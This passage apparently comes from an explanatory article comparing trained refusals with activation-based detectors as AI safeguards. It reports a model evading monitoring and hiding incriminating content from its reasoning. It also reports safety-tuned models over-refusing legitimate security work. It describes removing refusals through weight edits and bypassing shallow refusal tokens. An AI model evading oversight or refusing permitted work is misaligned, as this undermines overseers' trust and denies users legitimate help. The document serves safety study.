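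Training can build in some flexibility. OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that it refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. Astra also applies stricter limits, for instance on romantic role-play, when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. These settings work without retraining, but only for distinctions the developers anticipated.

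Operators can also put new instructions in the prompt. When tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 revealed worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app. Changing instructions is as quick as editing a rule, but it depends on the model following them.

A separate safeguard makes it easier to set different policies for different products. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code. This was reasonable because Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning such flaws into attacks.

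### Explaining a decision

When a GAVEL rule triggers, an operator can see the formula, its elements and the tokens that activated those elements. Someone who disagrees with the decision can check whether the policy was wrong or the detector made a mistake. Few activation methods offer this much detail, since most give only a score.

With ordinary refusal training, the only explanation is whatever the model says in its reply. Deliberative alignment produces written reasoning, which can be very informative. In the fireworks example, o3's reasoning described the first request as a technical calculation and the second as instructions for an explosive device. That showed where its judgements diverged and suggested a remedy, which was to judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

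Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its decision, though. OpenAI found that Astra could control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. A GAVEL report is safer in this respect because a separate program evaluates the formula, but GAVEL's detectors can still be wrong.

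### Judging an unfamiliar situation

The best argument for training is that it can use all of the model's knowledge. A trained model's answer can depend on who is asking, what they have already said and how it could help without causing harm. OpenAI tests this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and reports that Astra did considerably better than earlier models.

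Some policies may require reasoning to apply. In Sadhu and colleagues' crossed test of written rules, a language model beat chance only when it could reason before answering. Deliberative alignment trains models to reason this way, but a probe that reads only the prompt can't benefit from that reasoning.

A rule can still detect patterns that a language model misses. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested conversations in which an assistant slipped self-promotion into medical advice. GPT-4, asked to judge the text, detected 24% of them, while a GAVEL rule that combined trust-building with health topics detected 73%. But honest medical advice also builds trust, so the rule might flag many good answers too. Someone also had to think of the problem and write a rule for it.

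Training also used to have a clear advantage in producing partial answers, since most steering methods only push a model towards refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is meant to address this by steering the model first towards refusal and then towards a constructive alternative as it writes. It can only elicit alternatives the model can already produce, so it still depends on earlier training.

### Over-refusal

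Both approaches cause some over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Campbell and others that models fine-tuned for safety tend to refuse legitimate security tasks, such as protecting a system or analysing malware. Rules that detect topics have the same weakness because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary.

In Anthropic's recent products, the classifiers added as safeguards seem to interrupt users more than the model's own refusals do. The company reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on ordinary sensitive topics and says that Opus 5 is among the best recent models on this measure. But for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses.

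A company can tolerate more false alarms if a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, because the user loses less. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model, though the article calls the cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive.

Anthropic uses detectors for the most dangerous subjects, where it has deliberately accepted more false alarms. A model trained to be equally cautious about those subjects might refuse just as often, so detectors may not inherently cause more over-refusal than training.

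### Running costs

Refusal training adds no computation when the model runs, and may save some because refusals are short. It does require work beforehand to collect examples, train the model and test it. Deliberative alignment, however, can lengthen the model's reasoning before it answers.

Activation rules can use nearly as few computing resources as refusal training and safety fine-tuning. GAVEL's detector, for example, needs only about 150 megabytes of graphics memory. Resource use rises when a detector passes cases to a second language model or when a correction requires a search, as in SaP. Each new model also needs new activation data and thresholds, so a company that frequently updates its models must repeat this work each time.

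*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering can weaken trained refusals. A company that combines steering with refusal training therefore has to test them together after changing either one, which adds to the cost.

### Who can switch the safeguard off?

An activation rule works only if whoever runs the model also runs the detector. A company can ensure this for a hosted service such as Claude or ChatGPT, where users can't remove the detector. The rule offers little protection when a company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the detector.

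Refusal training is at least built into the weights, so someone who downloads the model gets its refusals without any extra setup. But people can remove this protection too, for example by deleting the refusal direction from the activations or changing the weights to the same effect. A 2023 paper by Qi and others, cited in *Steering Externalities*, found that further training can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it.

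Several studies described in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggest that safety training can be shallow, which may make it easy to undo. In a 2024 paper, Qi and others argued that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If an attacker gets the model past the point where it would normally say "I can't help", it may answer as if it had never been trained to refuse. A rule that checks every token could still detect harmful content later in the answer.

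Circuit Breakers tries to make trained safety deeper by changing the activations that produce harmful text, however that text begins. But the protection is still in the weights, so someone with access to them can train it away.

Companies sometimes remove both protections themselves to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biology skills with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. It also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals. Such tests are useful because refusals can hide what a model can do, but they require unprotected copies, which need strong security.

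### Why companies use both

OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers that monitor the model's use, and looks for abuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect cyberattacks. For Astra, it then put more effort into training the model itself. It tests Astra's behaviour without the classifiers so that good classifiers don't hide poor training.

A detector that reads a model's activations is useful even when the model is well trained. If Astra refuses 91.5% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, 85 get through. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would reduce this to eight or nine if its errors were unrelated to the model's. But prompts that get past the model may also get past the detector, because it relies on the same model's activations. If it caught only half of the 85, more than 40 would still succeed.

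Mishra and colleagues found that some harm detectors largely track the model's own tendency to refuse. A text classifier from another model may therefore add more protection than a probe alone, which is one reason to put both in a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites earlier results showing that classifier strength matters most to the robustness of the whole system. It therefore compares classifiers guarding two different Claude models and assumes that the models' own training made little difference.

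That finding concerns jailbreaks that seek help with a few catastrophic weapons, where a company can write a narrow policy and generate many examples. It is less likely to hold for the much larger range of everyday requests, where a good answer may need to be partial, tactful or adapted to the user's age. Training suits these cases better because the model has to write a good answer, and a detector can only flag a bad one.

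The two can also work together more closely than successive filters do. When OpenAI's monitoring identifies a high-risk account, Astra's trained refusal boundary becomes stricter for that user. The monitoring supplies information that a single conversation may not contain, and the model still determines the response to each request. Mistakes in the monitoring then affect every later conversation, so a wrongly flagged security researcher could face more refusals across a range of legitimate work.
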